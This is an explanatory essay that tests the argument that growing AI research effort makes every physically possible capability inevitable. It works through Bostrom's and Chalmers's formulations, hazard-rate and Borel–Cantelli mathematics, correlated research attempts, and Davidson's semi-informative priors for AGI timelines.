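# Does growing AI research effort make every possible capability inevitable?

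## The argument and its premises

Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI), or who worry about it, reason roughly as follows. A certain AI capability is possible, in the sense that no law of nature forbids it. More people, money and computing power go into AI research each year, and the labour of AI systems now contributes too. So sooner or later someone will build it. This is the inevitability argument. "Research effort" means all these inputs, and "capability" means something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

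AI companies have used the argument to explain their work. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of the company's leaders, gave their reasons for working on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than a system of general human ability. They cited the good it could do and the risk and difficulty of stopping it. They wrote that because the cost of building it falls each year and the number of actors trying rises, a halt would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the argument more strongly in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the creation of powerful AI "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", and that if one company held back, others would get there nearly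 as fast. Both companies sell AI, so the conclusion suits them. Some philosophers also defend it, and they state it more carefully.

### The argument in steps

Take as an example a system that can do any remote job a person can do, that is, any job someone could do from home through a computer. Applied to this system, the argument has five steps:

1. Nothing in the laws of nature rules out a system that can do any remote job a person can do.
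2. Research effort in AI continues, and it grows from year to year.
3. In each year in which the system does not yet exist, this research has some chance of producing it.
4. Over enough years, those chances add up to near certainty.
5. Therefore someone will eventually build a system that can do any remote job a person can do.

Step 1 is the easiest to accept, since human brains are physical and already do these jobs. Step 2 extends a recent trend without limit. Step 3 is a bigger leap than it seems, because a capability can be physically possible without a given year of research having any real chance of finding it. Step 4 is arithmetic, and it fails if the yearly chance of success shrinks fast enough.

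The Remote Labor Index gives a rough measure of how far along the research is in this example. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the main figure, the automation rate, as the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the test includes 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the best agent's rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. That is a fast rise, but the rate is still a long way from "any remote job". Even a perfect score would not show that AI can do any remote job, because many jobs lack the clear brief and end point of a freelance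 project.

### Existing, being in use, arriving by a date

The conclusion in step 5 is only that at least one system will have the capability at some point. It would be true even if that system ran in a single laboratory, was ruinously expensive and never had a customer.

Surveys of experts often cover a still weaker claim, that a capability will become possible to build. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 when various tasks would become "feasible" for AI. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. A feasible system may never be built, so the inevitability argument also has to show that somebody will decide to build it.

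Saying that a capability will be widely used is a stronger claim than saying it will exist, and even experts seem to confuse the two. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when the same would hold for every occupation. Both questions told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecast gave an even chance of all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116, a gap of 69 years between two events that look almost the same. The field has changed a great deal in the three years since, but the gap matters more here than the dates. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused it. They suggest that some people may have read the occupations question as one about adoption despite the instruction, or that the difference arose because only the tasks question told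 respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. If either suggestion is right, confusing feasibility with use, or leaving a background assumption unstated, can move a forecast by decades. Amodei explicitly separates existence from use, saying that powerful AI might be technically one or two years away while many of its effects on society take a few years longer.

Forecasts with dates can be checked against what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened in April 2026. The median expert put a 50% chance on an AI model reaching, by 2030, an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. The claim that a capability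 will "eventually" exist would be proved right if the capability arrived, but waiting can never prove it wrong, because a defender can always say it needs more time. Any case against it has to give reasons why the capability would never arrive.

People can believe that a capability is inevitable without believing that it will arrive soon. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, regards the full automation of work as inevitable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that he has also argued that advanced AI is several decades away.

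"Eventually" can also cover different spans of time. Step 5 needs the loosest reading, which is any point in the future, however distant. Someone deciding what to do about AI this decade needs a much tighter reading, so an argument that works over ten thousand years may not help a legislature decide.

### Inevitable, or inevitable if research continues

The word "inevitable" can also be read in two ways. It can mean that the capability will come whatever anyone does, or only that it will come if research continues. The five steps support at most the second reading, since step 2 assumes that research will continue.

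A person can also consistently expect something with confidence and deny that it is inevitable. In *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, Amy, a newcomer to the discussion site LessWrong, wrote that she was convinced human-level and superhuman AI were coming, yet saw no proof that people could not simply decide against them. The first person to reply agreed that people could in theory make that decision together, but said they probably would not, because the incentives to build are enormous and everyone able to build would have to refrain. This may well be a good forecast of human choices, but it doesn't show that people cannot stop. Much writing on the subject makes the same kind of forecast and calls it inevitability.

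### Bostrom's conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known general statement of the idea in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He starts with the mild expectation that if technology keeps developing across a broad front, humanity will in the long run acquire most of the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. He then proposes a bolder version, the technological completion conjecture, which states that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

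The mild version covers only most capabilities, so nothing certain follows from it about a system for remote work, which might be an exception. A conclusion about a particular capability requires the bold version, which covers all of them.

Bostrom uses "possible" to mean consistent with physical laws and material constraints. His claim is about capabilities, so a dead end in one technology does not count against it if another technology leads to the same result. He does not define "important" or "basic", which gives a defender some room to dismiss counterexamples. But the two words narrow the claim, and popular versions tend to omit them. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture*, as it stood in March 2023, applies the conjecture to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. That would include an AI system that plays some forgotten village card game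 at championship level. Nobody may ever bother to build one, and Bostrom's wording does not commit him to thinking that anybody will.

Bostrom points out that the conjecture is not a tautology and names two ways it could be false. A possible capability might be too difficult to achieve even with indefinitely long effort. Or a capability might be within reach, but nobody ever develops it even though research in general continues.

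He largely dismisses difficulty as an obstacle. If a capability requires many hard steps, each of which people can manage, the number of steps only delays it. Difficulty prevents a capability permanently only if it cannot be broken down into such steps. His example is an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, and that engineers could neither reach by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. He doubts that such barriers would block every route to a radically changed human condition, his subject in that part of the paper. That is a weaker claim than saying they block no route to any one capability.

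A reachable capability might still go undeveloped because people refuse to develop it or because they neglect it. A refusal would need enough supporters, would have to bind every country and every underground group, and would have to last, on the timescales Bostrom has in mind, for tens of thousands of years. Neglect worries him less. He grants that which capabilities come first depends on where the funding goes, but he thinks the neglected ones arrive too, either because work on something else happens to lead there or because general progress in instruments and understanding makes the problem so easy that a tiny effort is enough. In the running example, suppose no laboratory ever set out to automate remote bookkeeping. Models built for other purposes might still become so good at reading documents and using software that a small team could finish the job in a month.

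In a note he illustrates this with a box of large but finite volume, which stands for all the capabilities that possible technology could provide, and sand poured into it, which stands for research effort. How one pours the sand determines where it piles up first, but if the pouring continues, the whole box fills. The comparison is helpful partly because its assumptions are easy to see. The box has a fixed size, none of its compartments has a lid, and no sand leaks out. A capability that is possible but out of reach would be a compartment with a lid. And if each new layer took many times more sand than the one below, the box could stay mostly empty for a very long time.

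Bostrom says that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. His conjecture requires only that research does not effectively cease, so research need not grow. Growth matters to the inevitability argument because it brings forward the date when a capability is expected and may make up for problems getting harder.

### Chalmers's defeaters

A year later, in *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made a claim specifically about AI. His premise is that "There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters)", where "AI" means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries, which is deliberately more cautious than the decades that enthusiasts were predicting. His own credence in human-level AI before 2100 was somewhat over one half. The system in the running example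 would have to be more capable than Chalmers's "AI", since an average human cannot do every remote job. It lies somewhere between "AI" and "AI+", a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

The argument depends heavily on the phrase "absent defeaters". In the published paper, Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. If people try for a thousand years and never work out how to do it, no defeater has intervened, and his premise was false. This definition rules out the reading in a sceptical post on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), which discussed a talk in which Chalmers had presented the argument. The post took the phrase to mean absent anything that may get in the way, which would make the premise close to empty, since AI would come unless something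 stopped it.

The argument relies on the principle that people will do something if they have the capacity, enough motivation, and reasonably favourable circumstances. Two kinds of defeater can therefore stop them from using a capacity. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war that sets technology far back. Motivational defeaters are a lack of will to build AI, or a will to prevent it, perhaps by legal or military means. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were more likely, though he doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. He also conceded that the line between lacking a capacity and being kept from using it is blurred, since a shortage of resources could be described either way. This is awkward for an argument about research effort, because "we could have done it with more money" could describe either case.

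Suppose a world continues science in general but permanently bans human-level AI. If such AI is an important basic capability within reach, this world is a counterexample to Bostrom's conjecture, because scientific work continues but the capability is never obtained. It does not refute Chalmers's premise, because the ban counts as a defeater. Chalmers's claim is therefore safer than Bostrom's, but less useful for predicting whether AI will arrive.

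Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) drop the condition in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay from Mechanize. They conclude that full automation of work will come whatever people choose, so bans and barriers can only delay it. They base this on the history of invention and on the economic advantage of machines that replace workers over tools that assist them.

### Five assumptions

The argument for the remote-work system depends on all five of its assumptions, some of them unstated. If each has a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The argument therefore doesn't show that the system is inevitable, even if each assumption is likely. The chance that the system eventually exists could be higher than 59%, since it might arrive before one of the assumptions fails.

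1. The capability is reachable. Researchers can find and build the system with the time and resources they will actually have. Permission from the laws of physics is not enough.
2. Effort continues. No catastrophe or long decline ends AI research before the work is done.
3. Difficulty does not outrun effort. If each advance costs more than the last, a growing research budget can buy less and less progress.
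4. Some effort goes to this capability, either because people aim at it or because work on other things brings it close enough for a small team to finish.
5. Nobody stops it for good. A pause of twenty years does nothing to "eventually"; a prohibition would have to hold everywhere, and permanently.

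## How growing effort can turn a small chance into near certainty

Step 4 of the inevitability argument treats research as a gamble that people repeat until they win. One roll of a die has a one in six chance of landing on six. Over 20 rolls, the chance of at least one six is 1 − (5/6)^20, or about 97%. In general, k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. AI researchers use the same formula for language models that try a problem repeatedly. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives each problem its own p, which is smaller for harder problems.

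Research differs from dice in that the odds change over time. More people join in, and the work may get easier or harder. The standard way to handle this is the hazard rate, which here means the chance per year that someone achieves the capability, given that nobody has achieved it yet. It is the product of two factors:

h(t) = effort at time t × chance of success per unit of effort at time t

If 10,000 researchers work on the system that can do any remote job, and each researcher-year (one year of work by one researcher) has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, the hazard rate is 10,000 × 0.000001, or 1% a year. Nobody knows the real figures, so this section uses round numbers for illustration.

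To get from the hazard rate to the chance of success over many years, divide the years into very short slices of length dt. The chance of failing in one slice is 1 − h(t)dt, which is almost exactly exp(−h(t)dt), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Failing until year T means failing in every slice, so the chances multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

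P(not achieved by T) = exp(−H(T)), where H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

H(T) is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over time. As it grows, the chance of continued failure shrinks, and eventual arrival is certain if and only if H(T) grows without limit. If H(T) levels off at a finite value H, the capability has a chance of exp(−H) of never arriving. In *Survival Models*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, Rodríguez uses marriage as an example of an event that need not happen. Some people never marry, yet a demographer can still calculate marriage rates for the whole population.

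Step 3 of the argument is therefore too weak to support step 4. Step 3 is only that research has some chance of success every year, and those chances can add up to a finite total even if the years never end.

### Four cases

Each case in the table starts with a hazard rate of 1% a year. The percentages compound continuously, so growth of 5% a year multiplies effort by e^0.05, or about 1.051, each year.

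| Effort | Chance per unit of effort | Even odds after | Success within 30 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 69 years | 26% | 63% | Certain |
| Grows 5% a year | Constant | 30 years | 50% | Over 99.9% | Certain |
| Grows 5% a year | Falls 4% a year | 53 years | 30% | 82% | Certain |
| Grows 5% a year | Falls 8% a year | Never | 18% | 27% | 28% |

If effort and the chance of success per unit of effort both stay constant, the cumulative hazard after T years is 0.01 × T. The chance of success reaches 50% when the cumulative hazard is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), which takes about 69 years, and it reaches 99% after about 460 years. Success is therefore eventually certain even if effort never grows.

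If effort grows 5% a year and each unit of it stays as productive as before, the chance of success reaches 50% after about 30 years. Reaching that chance takes about 693,000 researcher-years whether or not the field grows. A constant 10,000 researchers need 69 years to do that much work, while the growing field does it in 30, by which time it has about 45,000 researchers.

The last row is the counterexample to the argument. The chance per unit of effort falls 8% a year while effort grows only 5%, so the hazard rate falls 3% a year. The cumulative hazard approaches 0.01/0.03, or one third, and the chance of ever succeeding is 1 − exp(−1/3), about 28%. Nearly all of that 28% comes in the first hundred years. The overall chance of never succeeding is 72%, even though annual effort after a century is 148 times its starting level.

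If the chance per unit falls only 4% a year, the hazard rate grows by 1% a year and success is eventually certain. When both rates are steady, effort must grow at least as fast as the chance per unit falls for success to be certain. Which row is closest to real AI research depends on how fast research productivity falls, which economists have tried to measure.

So growth is neither necessary nor sufficient for eventual success. Its surest effect is to shorten the wait, because extra effort raises the chance of success by any given date as long as the effort has any chance of working. Growth can also determine whether the capability ever arrives. If the chance per unit falls 4% a year and effort stays flat, the total chance of success is 22%. If effort instead grows 5% a year, success is eventually certain, but only if the growth continues forever. If effort levels off after 50 years while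 the chance per unit keeps falling at the same rate, the total chance is about 65%.

A hazard rate can even fall towards zero and still add up to infinity over time, if it falls slowly enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the same formula to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In one of their examples, the hazard rate is a growing factor, (1 + t)^k, multiplied by a shrinking one, (1 + t)^−2. If k is below 1, the total is finite and humanity may survive indefinitely. If k is above 1, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain, even though the hazard rate still falls towards zero for any k below 2. By the same mathematics, an infinite total makes it certain that researchers will eventually achieve a capability they are pursuing, but this can take a very long time. If the hazard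 rate starts at 1% a year and declines as 0.01/(1 + 0.01t), eventual success is certain, but the chance of having succeeded is 50% after 100 years and reaches 99% only after 9,900.

### Where a hazard rate might come from

Economists who model races between firms to invent something have often made the assumption in the first row of the table. Doraszelski (2003) calls these models memoryless, because the knowledge firms have gained from past research doesn't affect their current efforts. At the same level of spending, a firm that has worked on a problem for twenty years is no more likely to solve it in the next year than one that has just started. This describes AI research poorly, because each model builds on earlier ones. The hazard formula also allows the chance per unit of effort to rise as knowledge builds up or fall as the easy ideas run out. Anyone who projects an estimated chance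 of 1% a year forward unchanged is assuming that these gains and losses cancel out.

Basing the estimate on past successes also biases it upward. Rodríguez points out that the hazard rate among those who eventually experience an event is always higher than the rate in the whole population, which includes those who never will. In the last row of the table, the true hazard rate starts at 1% a year, but it starts at 3.5% if we count only the possible histories in which the capability eventually arrives. A list of successful inventions is the same kind of sample, so it will make a new capability seem closer than it is.

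### Attempts that fail together

The second Borel–Cantelli lemma is the mathematical result behind "keep trying and it will happen." If people make an endless series of independent attempts, and the chances of success add up to infinity, they are certain to succeed infinitely many times. Arthan and Oliva (2020) prove a quantitative version in *On the Borel-Cantelli Lemmas, the Erdős-Rényi Theorem, and the Kochen-Stone Theorem*. If the chances of independent attempts add up to at least N, the probability of at least one success is at least 1 − e^−N. For example, a thousand attempts with a 0.3% chance each add up to 3, which gives at least a 95% chance that one of them works. A large field can therefore expect to succeed even if each project in it will probably fail.

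The first Borel–Cantelli lemma shows that if the total is finite, it is certain that only finitely many attempts will succeed, whether or not they are independent. A success may still happen, as it does 28% of the time in the last row of the table.

Attempts are independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that another will succeed. Suppose every laboratory trying to build the remote-work system uses the same training method, and there is a 50% chance that no system trained this way can learn a job over months as a new employee does. If the method has this flaw, every laboratory will fail. The chance that at least one succeeds therefore cannot rise above 50%, however many laboratories join, unless one of them tries a different method.

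The hazard formula still holds here, because a hazard rate is by definition conditional on failure so far. Each failure makes it more likely that the hidden flaw exists, so the hazard rate falls. The mistake is to apply the first attempt's chance of success to every later attempt without accounting for the failures in between.

Attempts can also be correlated without sharing a fatal flaw. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analyse a language model that tries problems repeatedly. In their model, each problem has a hidden success rate, and the attempts are independent once that rate is fixed. They prove that the chance of at least one success is lower than the simple formula gives using the average success rate. For example, suppose the hidden rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average is 50%. Ten independent attempts at 50% would all fail about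 one time in a thousand, but ten attempts that share a hidden rate all fail one time in eleven. Correlation makes the chance of success rise more slowly, but Bay and Yearick show that with more attempts it still approaches the share of problems whose hidden rate is above zero.

AI systems now do part of AI research, and a laboratory can run many copies of one model, so its attempts may not be independent. Using different models may add less variety than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on benchmark questions and found that when both were wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. On one benchmark, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known link between them, did so on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, so better models won't necessarily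 make attempts more independent.

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 leading models about a hundred papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses that would extend the work. By a statistical measure of variety, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones for the materials papers and 2.6 for the biology papers. Drawing the ten hypotheses from ten different models raised these figures to 3.6 and 3.1.

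A larger comparison found a milder effect. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had five AI models and five agent designs generate 219,655 research ideas, then measured how far apart in meaning the ideas were. Within the same research area, the AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers. Ideas from different models or agent designs were also closer together, on average, than the human papers. The pattern held in all 12 fields except mathematics. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the larger one, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range of ideas.

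Human scientists who use AI may also concentrate on the same topics. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes an analysis of 41.3 million papers by James Evans and colleagues. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI adoption shrank the range of topics studied by 4.63%.

None of these studies measured whether research projects succeed or fail together. Teams with the same idea may pursue it in different ways until one gets it to work, while teams with different ideas can all fail because they share an assumption. A 7.5% fall in variety also leaves most of the variety in place. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that ten times as many AI researchers would have ten times the chance of a discovery. In the hazard formula, duplicated work lowers the chance per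 unit of effort, so the hazard rate grows more slowly than effort does.

### A capability that may be out of reach

Changing the method can remove a flaw in the method. If the capability itself is not reachable, no change of method will help. Let u be the probability that it is not reachable, and let H(T) be the cumulative hazard if the capability is reachable. Then:

P(achieved by T) = (1 − u) × (1 − exp(−H(T)))

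The total probability can never exceed 1 − u. If there is a 20% chance that the remote-work system is out of reach, the chance of ever getting it is at most 80%, and growth in effort affects only how fast the total approaches that limit. The chance would reach 50% after about 98 years instead of 69 with a constant hazard rate of 1%, and after about 36 years instead of 30 with effort growing 5% a year. If u were 60%, the chance would never reach 50%.

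The Kochen–Stone theorem extends the second Borel–Cantelli lemma to attempts that are not independent, and Arthan and Oliva state it as a lower bound on the chance of success. For a large number of attempts, the bound is the square of the sum of their individual chances, divided by the sum, over all pairs of attempts, of the chance that both succeed. Suppose the capability has an 80% chance of being reachable and, if it is, each of n attempts independently succeeds with probability p. Each attempt then has an overall chance of 0.8p, and any two both succeed with probability 0.8p². For large n, the bound approaches (0.8pn)²/(0.8p²n²), which is 0.8. This equals the ceiling of 1 − u, so with endless attempts the chance of success is exactly 80%, even though the individual chances add up to infinity.

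Failure should also raise the estimate of u, the probability that the system is out of reach. If the constant 1% hazard applies whenever the system is reachable, that estimate rises from 20% to about 40% after 100 years without success, and to 83% after 300. An observer's hazard rate therefore falls from 0.8% a year to about 0.6% after 100 years and under 0.2% after 300. The rate would also decline gradually if the problem were getting harder, but in this example the difficulty never changes.

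### How long "eventually" can be

The best-known illustration of certainty through repetition is the monkey that presses typewriter keys at random and, given endless time, types the complete works of Shakespeare. Woodcock and Falletta, in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, calculated what happens when time is limited. They assumed a keyboard with 30 keys, one keystroke a second, and a constant population of about 200,000 chimpanzees typing until the end of the universe, which they put 10^100 years away. One chimpanzee has about a 5% chance of typing "Bananas" in its lifetime. The whole population would almost certainly type "I chimp, therefore I am" before the universe ends, but its chance of typing the complete works of Shakespeare is about 6.4 × 10^−7448254.

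Adding chimpanzees would not help much. If they type independently, their hazard rates add, so doubling their number halves the expected wait, but the wait is too long by a factor with more than seven million digits. Unlike the chimpanzees, researchers learn from their mistakes, so these numbers are not evidence about AI. The example does show that a result can be certain given endless time and still have almost no chance of happening in any amount of time anyone will have.

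Research could end before it produces a given capability. If the capability has a constant hazard rate h, and an event that would end research for good has a constant hazard rate d, the chance that the capability comes first is h/(h + d). Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. A risk that small hardly matters if the capability has a hazard rate of 1% a year. But a capability with a one-in-a-million chance each year, which would be certain to arrive if research never ended, could have as little as a 47% chance of arriving before a natural extinction. Dangers that people create could shorten the time available much further. If they came to 0.1% a year, even the capability with a 1% hazard rate would have only a 91% chance of coming first.

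People making decisions usually consider a much shorter period. Over ten years, a constant hazard rate of 1% gives a 10% chance of success, and growth of 5% a year raises this only to 12% because it has little time to compound. Growth of 50% a year would raise it to 95%. However, effort would be 148 times its starting level by the end of the decade, and the calculation assumes that the last researcher to join is as likely to make the breakthrough as the first.

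## Forecasts that count researcher-years

The hazard formula requires a chance of success per unit of effort, and nobody can measure that chance for a system that does not exist yet. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to estimate it from the history of other research. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. The report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The system for remote work in the running example is similar, except that it would count however expensive it was.

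Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much research and computing power had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by a given date. He meant the answer as a starting point for others to adjust based on what AI systems can do.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of N days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance p of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise if we add two imaginary days to the N we observed, one with a sunrise and one without.

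Every year so far counts as a failure to build AGI. After N such years, the rule gives a 1/(N + 2) chance that AGI arrives the next year. After the 64 years from 1956 to 2020, that chance was 1 in 66, and the cumulative chance by the end of 2036 was about 20%.

Laplace's rule gives absurd results for the early years of AI research, even though its figure of 20% does not look absurd. At the Dartmouth conference of 1956, usually taken as the start of the field, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. The rule gives these results because it treats all values of p as equally likely, which ignores our knowledge that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

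### Four inputs

Davidson kept the constant but unknown chance and replaced Laplace's starting point with four choices of his own.

The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first attempt succeeds. He looked to several groups of comparable cases for guidance. Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had pursued and reached took a median of 75 years, though he tried to allow for the bias of including only successes. A notable unsolved conjecture in mathematics had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year. Technologies that transform work and society have been rare enough to suggest a ceiling of about 1 in 130 a year. He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on 1 in 300 per calendar year, with a preferred range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

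The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and the number of virtual successes is v, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is:

1 / (N + n/v)

Suppose the estimate starts at 1 in 100 and a hundred trials fail. With one virtual success, the value Davidson mostly used, the estimate drops to 1 in 200. With ten it drops only to 1 in 110, and with a tenth of one it drops to 1 in 1,100.

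The start date determines how many failures are counted. He mainly used 1956, but considered the objection that people have been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC. Counting every year since then equally would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22%. But this gives ancient years too much weight, because technology advanced so slowly then. When he weighted each year by technological progress, the years before 1956 counted as only 139 trials, and the chance was 3.1%.

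The last input is the definition of a trial. The simplest definition is one calendar year, regardless of how many people are working.

### Counting research instead of years

In the version based on research effort, one trial is a 1% rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. A tenfold rise therefore takes ln 10 / ln 1.01, or about 231 trials. Each further researcher-year counts for less than the one before, so going from one million researcher-years to ten million adds only as many trials as going from 10,000 to 100,000, although it takes a hundred times as much work.

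If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the number of trials per year stays the same in the long run. Growth of 4.3% a year gives about four trials a year, and growth of 11% gives about ten. Davidson took 4.3%, the average growth of the US research workforce from 1930 to 2014, as a normal pace. He chose the first-trial probability so that a field growing at that pace would get the same forecast as in the calendar-year version. He estimated from the number of published papers that the number of AI researchers was growing by 11% a year, which raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. The chance rose by a smaller factor than the number of trials per year because faster growth also means that more trials had already failed by 2020.

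Davidson used percentages because of a standard economic model of research, in which the level of technology A rises at a rate proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by A^φ, where φ is below 1. Over time, this makes A proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years. If φ is 0.5, A is proportional to R², and a 1% rise in R raises A by 2.01%. Davidson then assumed that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which means the chance is also constant from one 1% rise in R to the next.

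He also tried counting every researcher-year as a full trial, but rejected this approach. If the field kept growing exponentially, each year would add enough new trials to offset the evidence from past failures. Even after a thousand years of growing effort without AGI, the estimated chance of AGI in the next year would be as high as ever.

A third version defines a trial as a 1% rise in the largest amount of computing power used to develop a single AI system. It gives the highest central forecast, 15% by 2036, because Davidson expected computing power to grow much faster than the number of researchers.

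In his overall forecast, he initially gave a weight of 30% to each of the three versions and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He chose these weights by intuition, then adjusted them for the failures up to 2020.

| Davidson's forecast in 2021 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
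| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the model, lists the date when the model's central forecast reaches 50% only as later than 2100.

### Eventual success is an assumption

These forecasts are low for the near future, yet without the weight on impossibility each of them ends in certainty. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance that n trials all fail is:

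(299/300) × (300/301) × … × ((298 + n)/(299 + n)) = 299/(299 + n)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance of continued failure is 50% after 299 trials and 1% after 29,601, and it approaches zero as trials continue. The estimated chance of success per trial keeps falling, but as 1/(300 + n), which is slow enough that the sum of these chances grows without limit.

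The explanation is that the model allows p to take any value above zero but gives no probability to exactly zero. If p is constant and above zero, however small, success is certain given enough trials. Davidson acknowledged that his priors all implied AGI would "happen eventually" if the inputs to research grew without limit. This result comes from the model's assumptions about p, whatever first-trial probability he chose, and not from the history of technology or the number of AI researchers.

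The same would be true of alchemy. Davidson discussed applying the model to turning lead into gold, and suggested using an earlier start date and perhaps giving much more weight to impossibility. The earlier date would make success look further off, but only the weight on impossibility would allow for the alchemists never succeeding.

Readers can easily miss how much depends on this weight. Robin Hanson, an economist who reviewed a draft, began his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions and make readers search for them. Davidson states the assumption of eventual success plainly, but only in a late section on extensions to the model.

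In the calendar-year version, a 10% initial weight on impossibility caps the chance of ever getting AGI at 90%. The 64 years without AGI up to 2020 raise the weight to about 12%, so the cap falls to 88%. The change is much larger for someone who expected in 1956 that AGI would be easy. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 10 and a 20% initial weight on impossibility, the same failures raise the weight to 67%, so that person should have thought by 2020 that AGI was probably impossible.

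The weight combines "never" with "very late". Davidson raised it partly to cover the possibility that AGI has so many independent parts that a century of work would have almost no chance of completing them. The distinction hardly affects a forecast to 2036, but a claim about what will eventually happen depends on it.

Even if a forecaster gives no weight to AGI being impossible, its arrival can remain far from certain for an extremely long time. Davidson calculated what would happen if the number of AI researchers grew at 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stayed level. Trials would then become rarer, because each requires a 1% increase in an ever larger total of researcher-years. Seen from 1956, the chance that AGI had still not arrived would be 51% after 10,000 years of effort and 41% after 1.2 million years. If the number of researchers grew three times as fast until 2100, those figures would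 be 32% and 28%.

### Objections to the model

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who also reviewed the report, questioned its treatment of research as a series of identical trials. Research builds on itself, so AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, but the simple model gives the first year the highest chance of success. Davidson agreed that this was unrealistic. He tested versions in which AGI needs several separate achievements, in any order or one after another, while keeping the chance of success in the first century the same. After a few decades, the yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's. With a hundred separate achievements, the calendar-year forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%.

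The results stay close because none of these versions includes how many achievements are still missing, and there could be just one. If we knew that three were missing, that they were independent, and that people had worked on each since 1956, Laplace's rule would give each a 20% chance of being achieved by 2036, and all three together a 0.8% chance. The reply therefore works for Davidson's isolated observer, but not for someone who can see what today's systems lack.

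Another academic reviewer worried about events that would change the odds partway through, such as the election of a government hostile to AI research, or an attack on a country that seemed close to a breakthrough. The same reviewer disliked using a single probability for such deep uncertainty, because a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known would both get 50%. Davidson answered that a single number is fine for maximising expected value, that he had wanted to begin with the simplest version, and that readers should treat his results as one perspective among several. This is a reasonable defence of the forecast for 2036, but it does not support the inevitability argument, because the model cannot represent a lasting decision to stop.

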